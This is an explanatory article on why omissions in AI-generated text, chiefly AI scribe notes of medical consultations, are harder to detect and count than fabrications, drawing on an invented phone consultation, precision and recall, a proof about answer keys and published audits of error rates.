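# Why omissions are harder to detect than fabrications in AI-generated text

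## What are omissions and fabrications in a generated text?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text of its own. Hospitals and companies now use LLMs to draft short documents that stand in for something longer, such as the note of a doctor's appointment or the summary of a patient's hospital stay. Readers rely on the short document so that they don't have to go back to the longer material, which means they inherit the short document's errors. These errors can be fabrications, which are statements that the longer material does not support, or omissions, which are facts that the short document should contain but doesn't.

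A reviewer can compare a fabricated sentence with the original, but an omitted fact leaves no sentence to compare. Researchers have also paid much less attention to omissions. In a blog post, *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Reiter describes a quick search of the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. He got 96 hits for "hallucination", the usual research term for a fabrication, and none for "omission". He mentions trouble with omissions in law, machine translation, weather forecasting and programming, but most of the measurements come from medicine, where doctors have begun to use ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

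### An invented consultation

In this invented example, a woman phones her doctor about a cough, and the call yields ten facts. The middle column of the table gives the opinion of a colleague, also invented, who may have to treat her next and wants the note to contain everything needed to do so.

| Fact from the call | Should the note contain it? | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for five days | yes | yes |
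| Green phlegm | yes | yes |
| No chest pain | yes | yes |
| Asthma | yes | yes |
| Allergy to penicillin (her face swelled up) | yes | **no** |
| Works as a librarian | no | yes |
| Honey and lemon did not help | no | no |
| Daughter's wedding on Saturday | no | no |
| Doctor prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic, for five days | yes | yes |
| Doctor tells her to call back if breathless | yes | yes |

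An AI scribe then produces this note:

> Five-day history of cough with green phlegm and no chest pain. Has asthma. Works as a librarian. Chest clear on examination. Prescribed doxycycline for five days and told her to call back if breathless.

The call is the *source*, the material that the generated text has to represent. A *claim* is a single statement in the text that a reviewer can check on its own. The note's five sentences contain eight claims, and the call supports seven of them. It doesn't support "Chest clear on examination", because nobody can listen to a chest over the telephone. That claim is a *fabrication*, a claim without support in the source. A fabrication can still be true by luck, and her chest may in fact be clear.

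The note omits the penicillin allergy, so a doctor who opens it next month could prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found both faults. Two of the scribes invented physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In another case, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note left out the allergy status while recording a prescription. The study classes invented information as an "addition" and altered information, such as a changed dose, as a "wrong output". Both are fabrications in the sense above.

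Deciding what counts as a fabrication also takes some judgement, because careful people differ on whether a sound inference has "support in the source". In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis et al., 2022), five general practitioners marked the errors in notes of mock consultations, including notes written by doctors. A senior clinician who reviewed one doctor's note found nothing wrong with it. The "incorrect statements" that the evaluators had marked were conditions that the consulting doctor had inferred but the patient had never mentioned.

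### Leaving things out is what a summary is for

The note also leaves out the wedding and the honey and lemon, but nobody would call those omissions. In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians to list every fact in ten-minute consultations and got about 56 items per consultation. A note that included all 56 would be a poor one. *FineSurE* (2024), a method for scoring summaries, has a separate conciseness score that falls when a summary includes more than the key facts. Reiter contrasts summaries with translation, where one can assume that everything in the source belongs in the result. A summary needs only what its purpose requires, so someone has to know what that is to recognize an omission.

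A missing fact is an error only relative to an *inclusion criterion*, the rule that decides which facts should be in the text. The published definitions of omission all express this criterion with a word that requires judgement. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as "clinically important" information missing from the summary. Moramarco and colleagues refer to medical facts that "should be recorded", and *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) refers to details "expected based on the input". These phrases leave open to whom the information is important and who expects it. A definition of fabrication doesn't need such a word because it requires only the claim and the source.

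Lin and colleagues identify candidate omissions by scoring each sentence of a patient's record for salience and coverage. Salience is the estimated probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in the summary, given the whole record. Coverage is 0 if the summary lacks the content, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states it. A sentence is a candidate omission if it is among the *K* most salient and has a coverage of 0. They set *K* at 100 and describe it as adjustable. Raising *K* can add omissions to the list but not remove any, so the number found in the same summary depends on this choice.

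In most settings nobody has written down the criterion for what a text should include, and doctors use different ones. Savkov and colleagues print the fact lists that two doctors made from one mock consultation about a swollen elbow. Both lists include the patient's peanut allergy. One doctor graded it non-critical, a grade for things that a complete note should still contain, and the other graded it irrelevant. Leaving the allergy out of a note is therefore an omission only by the first doctor's criterion.

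Reviewers also agree less about omissions than about incorrect statements. Moramarco and colleagues measured agreement between the five practitioners' error counts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level of chance. The practitioners reached 0.541 for incorrect statements and 0.374 for omissions, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on omissions largely to style, since some doctors write nearly everything down and others only the essentials.

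Written criteria seem to help language models agree on which details are important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two models graded the importance of the same consultation details. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177. With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.662, but the second comparison also used a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase.

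Some criteria are written down. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, calls for every patient's electronic record to show drug allergy status as "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". Under such a rule, leaving out allergy status is an error even when the patient has no allergies. But the rule applies to the record as a whole. If the record of the woman with the cough already lists her penicillin allergy on another page, a note that doesn't repeat it doesn't break the rule, even though the colleague in the example may still want it there.

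### Precision and recall

Two fractions put numbers on the two kinds of error. In the form that Savkov and colleagues use for consultation notes, they are:

- precision = correct claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text
- recall = required facts present in the text ÷ all required facts

The invented note contains eight claims, seven of them correct, so its precision is 7/8, or 88%. It includes six of the seven facts the colleague needs, so its recall is 6/7, or 86%.

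Anyone with the note can count the eight claims used to calculate precision, but recall depends on which facts the reader requires. The colleague required seven, and another colleague could require different ones. If someone required all ten facts, recall would be 7/10, or 70%. A surgery that keeps allergies on a separate page and does not want them in notes would require only six facts, all of which are in the note, so recall would be 100%. Precision is 88% in all three cases.

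High precision is also easy to get by writing very little. If the note said only "Five-day history of cough", its precision would rise to 100% while its recall would fall to 1/7. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) criticizes the common tests of whether a model's output is faithful to its source on these grounds. They score the claims a model makes but ignore those it leaves out, so they do not penalize uninformative answers.

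Recall also has a weakness because it gives the phlegm and the allergy equal weight. Savkov and colleagues therefore also compute it over critical facts alone. If the critical facts in the example are the asthma, the allergy and the prescription, recall drops to 2/3. *QuestEval* (2021), an automatic scoring method, weights each fact by how likely a human summary is to include it.

Papers define precision differently. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a generated note with a reference note by a human author, and counts a claim as precise only if the reference supports it. If the reference contained only the seven required facts, the librarian claim and the fabricated examination would both fail, and precision would be 6/8. *DocLens* checks support in the source separately and calls this attribution. Its recall is the share of the reference's claims that the generated note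 also supports, so one author's choices determine what the generated note should include.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the doctor had told the patient to start the tablets only if she felt no better by Friday. "Prescribed doxycycline for five days" would still be true, but most readers would conclude that she was already taking them. Moramarco and colleagues found a similar problem in their models' output, where a note described a patient who was off sick for a few days as "not working", which made him look unemployed. They classed this as a misleading statement, separate from factual errors and omissions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) classes a lost qualifier as an omission, along with the use of "antibiotic given" in place of a drug's name and dose.

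Dropping a qualifier can also create a fabrication. In their paper on LLM judges, Fox and colleagues give the example of a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion", which became a definite diagnosis in the written note. A workable rule is to call the missing words an omission if the source supports the remaining sentence as it stands, and to call that sentence a fabrication if it claims more than the source does. The rule does not settle every case, because people can disagree about what a sentence claims.

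Another difficulty arises when a fact disappears from one place but survives in another. Suppose the invented note ended with "Prescribed doxycycline because of her penicillin allergy". The note would still have no entry for allergies, where a doctor in a hurry would look, but it would mention the allergy. Fox and colleagues call such a mention a restatement trace. If the sentence were "Prescribed doxycycline rather than amoxicillin", it would only hint at the allergy, which is close to what they call a fragment trace.

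Such traces are common. Of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in clinical notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete a fact from a note completely, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. It rejected most of the others because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Whether a trace is enough again depends on the criterion, which may require a fact to appear in a particular place. A note that mentions an allergy only outside the allergy field fails a rule that the field must be filled in, but meets a rule that the reader must be able to learn of the allergy.

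### Three situations for a reviewer

An omission is easiest to establish when the reviewer has a fixed source and a written criterion for what the text must include, such as a recording of a call and a form that requires an entry for allergies. The reviewer then knows which facts to look for and where.

More often, the reviewer has a fixed source but no written criterion for what the text must include. The woman's doctor has the recording but no list of what a note about a cough must contain, and has to decide from training and habit. Most clinical notes and summaries are like this, so two competent reviewers can find different numbers of omissions without either making a mistake.

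The third situation is advice with no bounded source. Suppose the woman had typed her symptoms into a chatbot and asked what to do. No transcript contains everything a good answer should mention, and the chatbot may need to ask about allergies unprompted. The wording of her question only partly determines what the answer should cover. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, counts failing to address key parts of a multi-part question as an omission. Beyond that, there is no definite list of facts to measure recall against. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* points out that recall scores for open-ended text depend on facts that somebody has retrieved or sampled, and such a collection is always incomplete.

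In any of these situations, the reviewer may be an LLM judge, a language model prompted to review another model's output. The last step is often a sign-off, in which a named person approves the text before other people rely on it. Fox and colleagues observe in their census that the reassurance offered for ambient scribes is that a clinician signs every note.

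## Why can a fabrication be looked up when an omission must first be thought of?

Suppose a reviewer has the invented note and a recording of the call. To look for fabrications, he searches the recording for each claim in the note, starting with the five-day history of cough, and he is finished after eight claims. To look for omissions, he has to start from a fact missing from the note, and reading the note won't give him that fact.

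### Two sets and two searches

Let C be the set of claims in a text and R the set of facts that should be in it. The argument has four steps:

1. To find every fabrication, a reviewer has to go through C and search the source for each member.
2. To find every omission, he has to go through R and search the text for each member.
3. He already has C, because the text consists of it.
4. He does not have R unless somebody has written it down. Otherwise he must produce its members himself before he can search for any of them.

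*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on knowledge bases, which are structured collections of facts such as Wikidata. It compares a knowledge base with a hypothetical ideal one that contains every true statement about its subject. A knowledge base is correct if all its statements are in the ideal one, and complete if it also contains every statement in the ideal one. Although both definitions refer to the ideal knowledge base, anyone can test correctness by taking statements from the real one and finding out whether each is true. A test of completeness has to start with statements from the ideal knowledge base, which nobody has.

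Reiter describes the same difference in how researchers evaluate texts. They usually detect hallucinations by splitting a text into facts and checking each one. To detect omissions, they need a "gold standard" list of the content that the text should include, and they agree less on what to do without one. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a method for scoring long answers, extracts claims from the answer itself but has to build the reference facts from documents that it retrieves separately.

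The table counts the steps for the phone call and for a longer consultation with 40 facts and a 12-claim note. It assumes that half of the 40 facts belong in the note.

| | Phone call | Longer consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the source | 10 | 40 |
| Claims in the note | 8 | 12 |
| **To check for fabrications:** searches of the source | 8 | 12 |
| **To check for omissions:** decisions on whether a fact belongs in the note | 10 | 40 |
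| **To check for omissions:** searches of the note | 7 | 20 |

Checking for omissions takes 17 steps for the phone call and 60 for the longer consultation, while checking for fabrications takes 8 and 12. Forty facts is a realistic number for a consultation. The clinicians who listed everything in ten-minute consultations found about 56 items, and the fact sheets that Fox and colleagues compiled average 25 to 33 core facts, depending on the set of consultations.

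Checking for omissions does not always take longer than checking for fabrications. If a form has five compulsory entries, a reviewer can check a 12-claim note for omissions with five searches, whereas checking every claim for fabrication takes 12 lookups. The reviewer doesn't have to decide what belongs in the note, because whoever designed the form has already decided. The 10 or 40 decisions in the table are the ones needed to produce R.

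Software has to do this work too. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, give a formula for one of their methods, which splits an answer and its sources into single statements and compares them in pairs. With *a* statements in the answer and *s* relevant statements in the sources, the number of comparisons is:

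- 2 × *a* × *s* + *s* × (*s* − 1)

For 12 claims and 40 relevant source statements, this comes to 960 + 1,560 = 2,520 comparisons. Checking each claim against each source statement in one direction would take 480. The 1,560 comparisons match source statements only with each other, partly so that the method does not count the same missing fact twice.

However, the number of comparisons is a poor measure of difficulty. Dejl and colleagues also gave a language model the question, the sources and the answer together and asked it to list the covered and missing facts. This simple method did surprisingly well against the more elaborate ones, although it was less robust and gave less detailed results.

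### Sampling the text

A reviewer who cannot check every claim can check a random sample, but sampling the text only helps with fabrications. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes with eight claims each. An auditor draws 200 of the 8,000 claims at random and finds 10 that the source does not support. She can estimate that 5% of all claims are fabricated, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

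She can't use the same 200 claims to estimate how many facts the notes omit, because every claim she draws is in a note and so is not an omission. Drawing all 8,000 would not help. The invented note's recall ranged from 70% to 100% depending on what the reader required, although its wording never changed, so no calculation on the wording alone could have given the right recall for every reader.

Some features of a text may still correlate with omissions. Very short notes probably leave out more than long ones, so an auditor could use length to predict the omission rate. But somebody would first have to measure how length and omissions are related by comparing other notes with lists of required facts.

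She can also sample the source, for example by drawing 200 facts at random from the recordings and asking a clinician which belonged in the notes. If the clinician picks 120 and 18 of those are missing, the estimated omission rate is 15% by that clinician's inclusion criterion. This works because the recordings give her a sampling frame, a set of facts to draw from. The method does not cover required facts that nobody mentioned in the call, and it cannot be used for a chatbot's advice.

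### A proof about answer keys

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They study answer keys that language models write, such as a list of every English word with a certain meaning. A key can include a word that does not belong, which they call an over-inclusion, or omit a word that does. Their "Observation 2" concerns a reviewer who has to find the errors in a finished key.

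The reviewer in the proof can, unrealistically, name any candidate word and learn at once, without error, whether it belongs in the key. However, he is allowed too few questions to check every candidate outside the key, and he has no separate information about how many words belong or what categories they should cover. Under these conditions he can find every word that was wrongly included, but he cannot certify that the key omits nothing.

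The appendix proves this by constructing two cases that look identical to the reviewer. In both, there are 100 candidate words, and the key lists 8 of them. The reviewer asks whether each of the 8 belongs, which finds any over-inclusion. He may ask about only 91 of the other 92 words, and the answer is "no" every time. The key has an omission if the last word belongs and none if it doesn't. The reviewer gets the same answers in both cases, so he cannot know which one he is in.

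Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor", where a witness is an item that proves the error. A word wrongly included in the key is its own witness because it appears there. To prove an omission, the reviewer has to think of a word that belongs in the key but is missing, which is what the key's writer failed to do.

They also conclude that a reviewer who only deletes errors can raise precision but not recall. If he strikes "Chest clear on examination" from the invented note, its precision rises from 7/8 to 7/7, but its recall remains 6/7 however often he repeats the review. A reviewer who also proposes additions can raise recall, but he may add new errors.

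The proof is about certainty, and it applies to people as much as to machines. The researchers themselves say it supports the claim that "omission cannot be certified absent", not that "omission cannot be noticed". In the example, a reviewer who picked his 91 words at random would still have a 99% chance of naming any particular omitted word.

Separate information can also reveal a gap without revealing what is missing. Razniewski and colleagues describe a text that states that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Anyone with a list of 217 winners knows that it is incomplete, but still has to find the missing name. Chen and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a count is unavailable when the correct set is what the author is trying to work out.

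They did not test every kind of help a reviewer might get. The untested kinds they list include the correct number of answers and a checklist of categories. They describe Observation 2 as robust to these, which seems too strong because the observation holds only for a reviewer who has neither.

The proof also depends on how many candidates are outside the key. A reviewer with only seven questions could not certify that all eight listed words are correct, for the same reason that he cannot certify completeness with 91. The asymmetry arises because keys are usually short and the space outside them is usually large. In the phone call, that space is small. Seven of the ten facts are in the note, and a reviewer who listens to the whole call can consider the other three. Observation 2 does not apply to him as long as everything the note should contain came up in the call. It also cannot explain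 every omission in the researchers' experiments. In one of them, they showed the reviewer, a language model, all 15 candidate words, and it still missed some.

A reviewer with an answer key also checks for both kinds of error against one set of correct answers, while a reviewer of a clinical note checks for fabrications against the source and for omissions against the inclusion criterion. The librarian claim would be an over-inclusion if judged by a key, but in the note it is only unnecessary. A real reviewer also has no one who can say without error what belongs in the note, as the two doctors' disagreement over the peanut allergy showed.

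### Both errors are absences

One objection to the argument is that looking up a fabrication is harder than it sounds. A fabrication is itself an absence, since the source lacks the support that the claim needs. To establish that nobody examined the woman's chest, the reviewer has to go through the whole call, because the examination could have come up at any point. (Here the telephone settles the matter, but few fabrications are so convenient.)

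Confirming a suspected omission can even take less work than confirming a suspected fabrication. In the longer consultation, a reviewer who suspects that a claim is fabricated has to check it against 40 source facts, while one who suspects that the note omits a particular fact has to check only 12 claims. A source is normally longer than its summary, so the fabrication usually requires the longer search.

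This objection is correct and narrows the argument, because both checks can end in searching an entire document and finding nothing. But a fabricated claim supplies its own search term. A reviewer who reads "chest clear" knows to listen for an examination, and he can search a transcript for "chest", "breathing" or "listen". The missing allergy gives him no words to search for, so he has to think of allergies for some other reason or come across the allergy while going through the call.

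Having a search term doesn't guarantee a simple search, whether for a claim's support in the source or for a required fact in the generated text. *LongRecall* (2025), a method for measuring recall, allows several claims together to cover one required fact. For example, a note might state that a patient takes one tablet twice a day and that each tablet contains 250 mg. Only together do these claims give the daily dose of 500 mg. In principle, any of the 4,095 possible combinations of 12 claims could cover a required fact. But any of more than a trillion combinations of the 40 source facts could support a claim, so this complication does not make omissions harder to confirm than fabrications.

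### Discovery and verification

To check for an omission, a reviewer must first think of a fact that should be in the text (discovery) and then find out whether it is there (verification). If a colleague asks whether the note records any allergies, she has done the discovery for him, and he can look up the answer by reading five sentences.

This is why an omission can look obvious afterwards. Once somebody has pointed out the penicillin allergy, anyone can confirm that the note lacks it, but that doesn't show that a reviewer would have found it unprompted. Fox and colleagues apply the same distinction to LLM judges. They hypothesize that a model can check for a named fact but has nothing to check when asked only "is anything missing?"

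*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) presents a method that takes a source, a summary and one fact that somebody has already chosen, and tests whether the summary covers that fact. The researchers state that choosing the facts is outside the method's scope.

The method changes the fact in the source but not in the summary. One example changes the share of primary schools that performed well from "nearly three quarters" to "nearly two thirds". A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source. The summary's probability should fall if it mentions the three quarters, because the altered source no longer supports that figure, and should change less if it omits the figure.

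They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained the chosen fact and the other omitted it. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best other method they tried scored 0.640. But the probabilities also shifted when the researchers only reworded the fact in the source, and after they corrected for this, a simpler version of their method scored 0.591 to 0.624.

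Even when the fact is named, checking whether a text includes it is therefore not trivial for software. The models in this test had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about stronger models and no evidence about people. Still, the scores suggest that thinking of the missing fact is not the only difficulty. As the restatement and fragment traces in clinical notes showed, a reviewer who knows which fact to look for may still have to decide whether an indirect mention is enough.

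Readers can sometimes discover an omission from clues in the text itself. They may notice an empty field under the heading "Allergies" or a numbered list that jumps from 3 to 5. A doctor who knows that amoxicillin is often chosen for an ordinary chest infection might wonder why a patient got doxycycline instead. Readers notice these clues because the text differs from what they expect, so a reader without that expectation sees nothing odd. A text can also omit a fact without leaving any clue.

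### With a fixed source

Omissions are much easier to discover when there is a fixed source to check against. The reviewer of the phone call can play the recording, hear the woman say that her face swelled up, and recognize that this belongs in the note, without having to think of penicillin first. Recognizing an important fact is easier than recalling one unprompted, and if he listens to the end, he can be sure he has considered every fact in the call.

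If he also has a written inclusion criterion, the two checks differ mostly in how much work they take. He applies the criterion to each of the 40 facts and searches the note for those that qualify, which is slow but has a definite end. Checking a translation for omissions does not require a criterion, and Reiter notes that MQM, a standard protocol for evaluating translations, includes such a check.

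A written criterion helps this much only if it is precise. Razniewski and colleagues point out that an ideal list is easy to define for some kinds of fact and not for others. One can list every member state of the United Nations, but it is unclear whether a list of Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin, should also include going for walks or eating chocolate. "Clinically important" is closer to "hobby" than to "member state", so a reviewer using that criterion can still go through the whole source but has to judge each fact himself.

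The source can also lack something that the text needs. If the doctor had never asked about allergies, the recording would not mention them, and a reviewer who compared the note with it fact by fact would find no omission. Yet the NICE standard would still require the patient's record to show an allergy status, if only "unable to ascertain". Because checking the source reveals only facts that the text left out, the reviewer needs a criterion from outside the source to notice a question that nobody asked.

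### Without a bounded source

The contrast between the two errors seems weaker when there is no bounded source to check a text against. Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about her cough, and the answer claims that honey shortens bacterial infections by two days. If a reviewer searches for a study that found this and finds none, one might still exist somewhere he didn't look. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for assessing long answers, describes checking each piece of information against reliable sources as time-consuming, costly and often prone to errors.

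So fabrications can become hard to check too, and the phone call was easy to check only because the recording was available. But the reviewer of the chatbot's answer still knows which claims to check. If the answer contains 12 claims, he can report that he confirmed 10 and found no support for 2. He has no such list for omissions, so he cannot tell when he has thought of everything.

Researchers who want to measure recall in this situation need a substitute for R. Dejl and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to identify a definite set of facts that an answer should include, so they measure completeness against a fixed collection of documents, which they assume contains all the key information. *Beyond Precision* likewise takes its reference facts from documents retrieved for the question. Both approaches treat open-ended advice as if it had a bounded source, so an important fact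 that none of the documents mention can never count as an omission.

Another approach uses no list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to write accurate long answers, calls it "infeasible" to define the complete set of expected facts and uses a measure called Recall@K instead. Someone chooses *K*, the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. Recall@K is the number of supported facts in the answer divided by *K*, capped at 1.

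The invented note contains seven supported claims, so its Recall@K is 100% at *K* = 7, even though it omits the penicillin allergy. One of the seven is the patient's job as a librarian. *FactReasoner* contains an example of the opposite problem, an answer with a precision of 0.43 and a combined score of 0.57 at *K* = 7. These figures fit an answer with 14 claims, 6 of them supported, which would make its Recall@K 6/7. By this measure the answer is missing one fact, but no particular fact corresponds to the gap. Dejl and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that a suitable *K* is hard to choose.

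### What does the reviewer need to know?

A reviewer can find an omission without already knowing every relevant fact, contrary to a strong version of the argument. In the phone call example, the reviewer didn't know about the woman's allergy until he played the recording. He could still find the omission, but he needed the recording and enough medical knowledge to recognize that the allergy mattered.

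A weaker version of the claim still holds despite the objections. A reviewer needs some way to identify the facts that should be in the text, and he cannot rely on the text alone. He can go through the source, use a form or checklist, ask a colleague for her own list, or draw on what he knows about similar cases. Even clues inside the text help only when he combines them with knowledge he brings to it.

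He can show that a text is incomplete by finding one required fact that it lacks, but to find all its omissions he needs a method that generates every member of R. If his checklist for the phone call contains six of the seven required facts but not the allergy, he will find all six in the note and conclude that it is complete.

To certify that nothing is missing, a checker also needs a reason to believe that his method lists everything the text should contain. Checking the text more carefully can't give him that reason, because it doesn't test the method. His checklist may also omit something, which raises the original problem again. He can rely on a written rule if it fixes the required entries, or read the whole source if everything required must come from one bounded source. Open-ended advice has no such rule or source, so he can report only which facts he looked for.

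## How often do AI summaries leave out something important, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Most studies that count both kinds of error in AI-written clinical notes find more omissions than fabrications. But the size of the gap varies widely, and a large audit from August 2026 found more fabrications. The studies examine different products and count errors in different ways. Anyone counting omissions has to decide what a note should contain, notice that something is missing, and judge whether it matters, and each step can change the total.

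### Rates per sentence and per note

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had an LLM write 450 notes from mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The paper reports rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, but these percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that omissions were a little over twice as common.

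| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Published rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The omission percentage is low because a transcript is much longer than a note and includes small talk that nobody would record. Per note, omitted sentences outnumber hallucinated ones by nine to one. Among major errors, meaning those that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, the ratio is a little over three to one. Even these ratios are approximate, because a patient may take three sentences to describe a symptom that a note would cover in one.

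The figures are also averages over 18 versions of the software. A new prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 between two versions, each tested on 25 consultations. The prompt included an instruction to always record whether the patient had drug allergies, which gave the model part of a criterion for what to include. Another version, in which the model first split the transcript into separate facts, had 47 major omissions.

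Errors can also be counted by the share of notes that contain at least one. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians assess AI drafts of their own visit notes. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. They were asked whether a draft left out anything they would have included, so each used their own standard. They typically assessed a draft about four hours after the visit, and would not have reported the omission of a fact they had forgotten by then.

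In their census of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%). The rate ranged from 21% to 42% across the products. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some of the errors. If invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, the rate falls to 24.8%. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes, which is close to the physicians' 18%, although the two studies looked for them in very different ways.

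### Omissions as a share of all errors

Several audits instead report omissions as a percentage of all the errors they found. Fox and colleagues compare three of them:

- Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had trainee doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.
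- Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.
- Kernberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4 write three notes for each of 14 cases. Omissions were 86.3% of the errors.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations and got a similar figure, 83.8%.

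These shares don't measure how often a scribe omits something. Suppose a scribe's average note has eight omissions and two fabrications, so omissions are 80% of the errors. If the vendor cuts the average to one fabrication, the notes get better, but the share of omissions rises to 89%.

The counts also don't measure how much the omissions matter. Draper and colleagues asked four doctors to grade every error from 1 to 5 and classed an error as severe if its average grade was 4 or more. Only 5.3% of omissions were severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations and 17.6% of other factual errors. Yet omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the severe errors. These percentages work out to about 44 severe omissions and 29 severe hallucinations per 1,000 errors.

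A single fabrication was also more likely to be serious than a single omission in the other two studies that graded severity. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major but only 17% of omissions. In Taylor and colleagues' study, physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 drafts with hallucinations and 7 of the 64 with omissions. How researchers define an omission may explain part of this difference. Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail from the consultation that was missing from the summary, and a criterion that broad includes many details a doctor could reasonably leave out.

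The census by Fox and colleagues found more fabrications than omissions, the reverse of the usual pattern. Of its 618 verified errors, 143 (23.1%) were omissions and 388 were fabrications, counting both invented and altered information.

### Smaller tests in a hospital, a government and a newsroom

Ten physicians at a Californian health system tried a tool that summarizes patients' existing charts. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, sorted the physicians' written comments on 147 summaries. Missing information came up 46 times, and hallucinations or errors 5 times. These counts include only what the physicians noticed and chose to mention, so they can't be read as error rates.

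The tool also used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could handle only a few notes at a time. The physicians complained about technical limits of this kind 27 times. Newer models can read far more text, which should prevent some omissions. But in other cases the missing fact was in a note the tool had read. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

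Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave two simulated recordings to companies seeking to sell AI scribes to doctors, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that, among the scribes of the 20 approved companies, nine fabricated information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.

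Seventeen scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both. A graphic in the report uses the count of six, which makes omissions look like the least common problem, but using 17 would make them the most common. The companies also produced the notes themselves, unobserved. They attested that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

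Outside medicine, the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a team of researchers tested four chatbots on records of local government meetings for the Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025). The chatbots' long summaries (about 500 words) contained only about half the facts in long summaries written by people. In short summaries (about 200 words), three of the four chatbots included more facts than the human writers did. The human version served as the fact list for scoring the long summaries, so a chatbot that selected different but equally sensible facts would have scored badly.

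### How strict is the reviewer?

Fox and colleagues used language models to find the errors in their census. One model went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular type of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models, one of which had also done the searching, were then told to try to refute each of these and to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. A third model broke ties.

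The search for fabricated content produced 395 candidates, of which 97 (24.6%) survived, while the search for omissions produced 1,284, of which only 78 (6.1%) survived. The total of 143 omissions is higher because other passes also found some. If omissions had survived at the same rate as fabrications, the search for omissions would have yielded about 316, and omissions would have been the largest class of error in the census.

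The instruction to reject reported errors whenever possible makes omissions easier to dismiss than fabrications. If a note records a chest examination that isn't in the transcript, a reviewer can hardly defend the note. But if a note leaves out the patient's allergy, the reviewer can agree that it is missing and still argue that the note didn't need it.

To find out why the models had rejected so many omissions, Fox and colleagues had another model pass classify 40 of the rejections:

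| Reason for rejecting the omission | Number |
|---|---|
| The fact was not important enough | 17 |
| This kind of note did not require it | 9 |
| The note stated it somewhere else | 10 |
| The rejection was a mistake | 3 |
| The transcript never contained the fact | 1 |

A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten of these rejections, felt able to judge eight, and considered none of the eight a mistake. So the low survival rate doesn't show that the models discarded hundreds of important omissions. Among omissions that the models rated highly important, 15.3% survived, almost the same as the 15.7% for highly important candidates of every kind.

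Other checks suggest that the standard was too strict for errors in general. The same physician and an independent clinician reviewed 13 rejected candidates, of various kinds, that the models had rated highly important, and judged all 13 to be real errors. However, they accepted nearly everything they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians asked to check flagged errors may tend to agree that they are errors.

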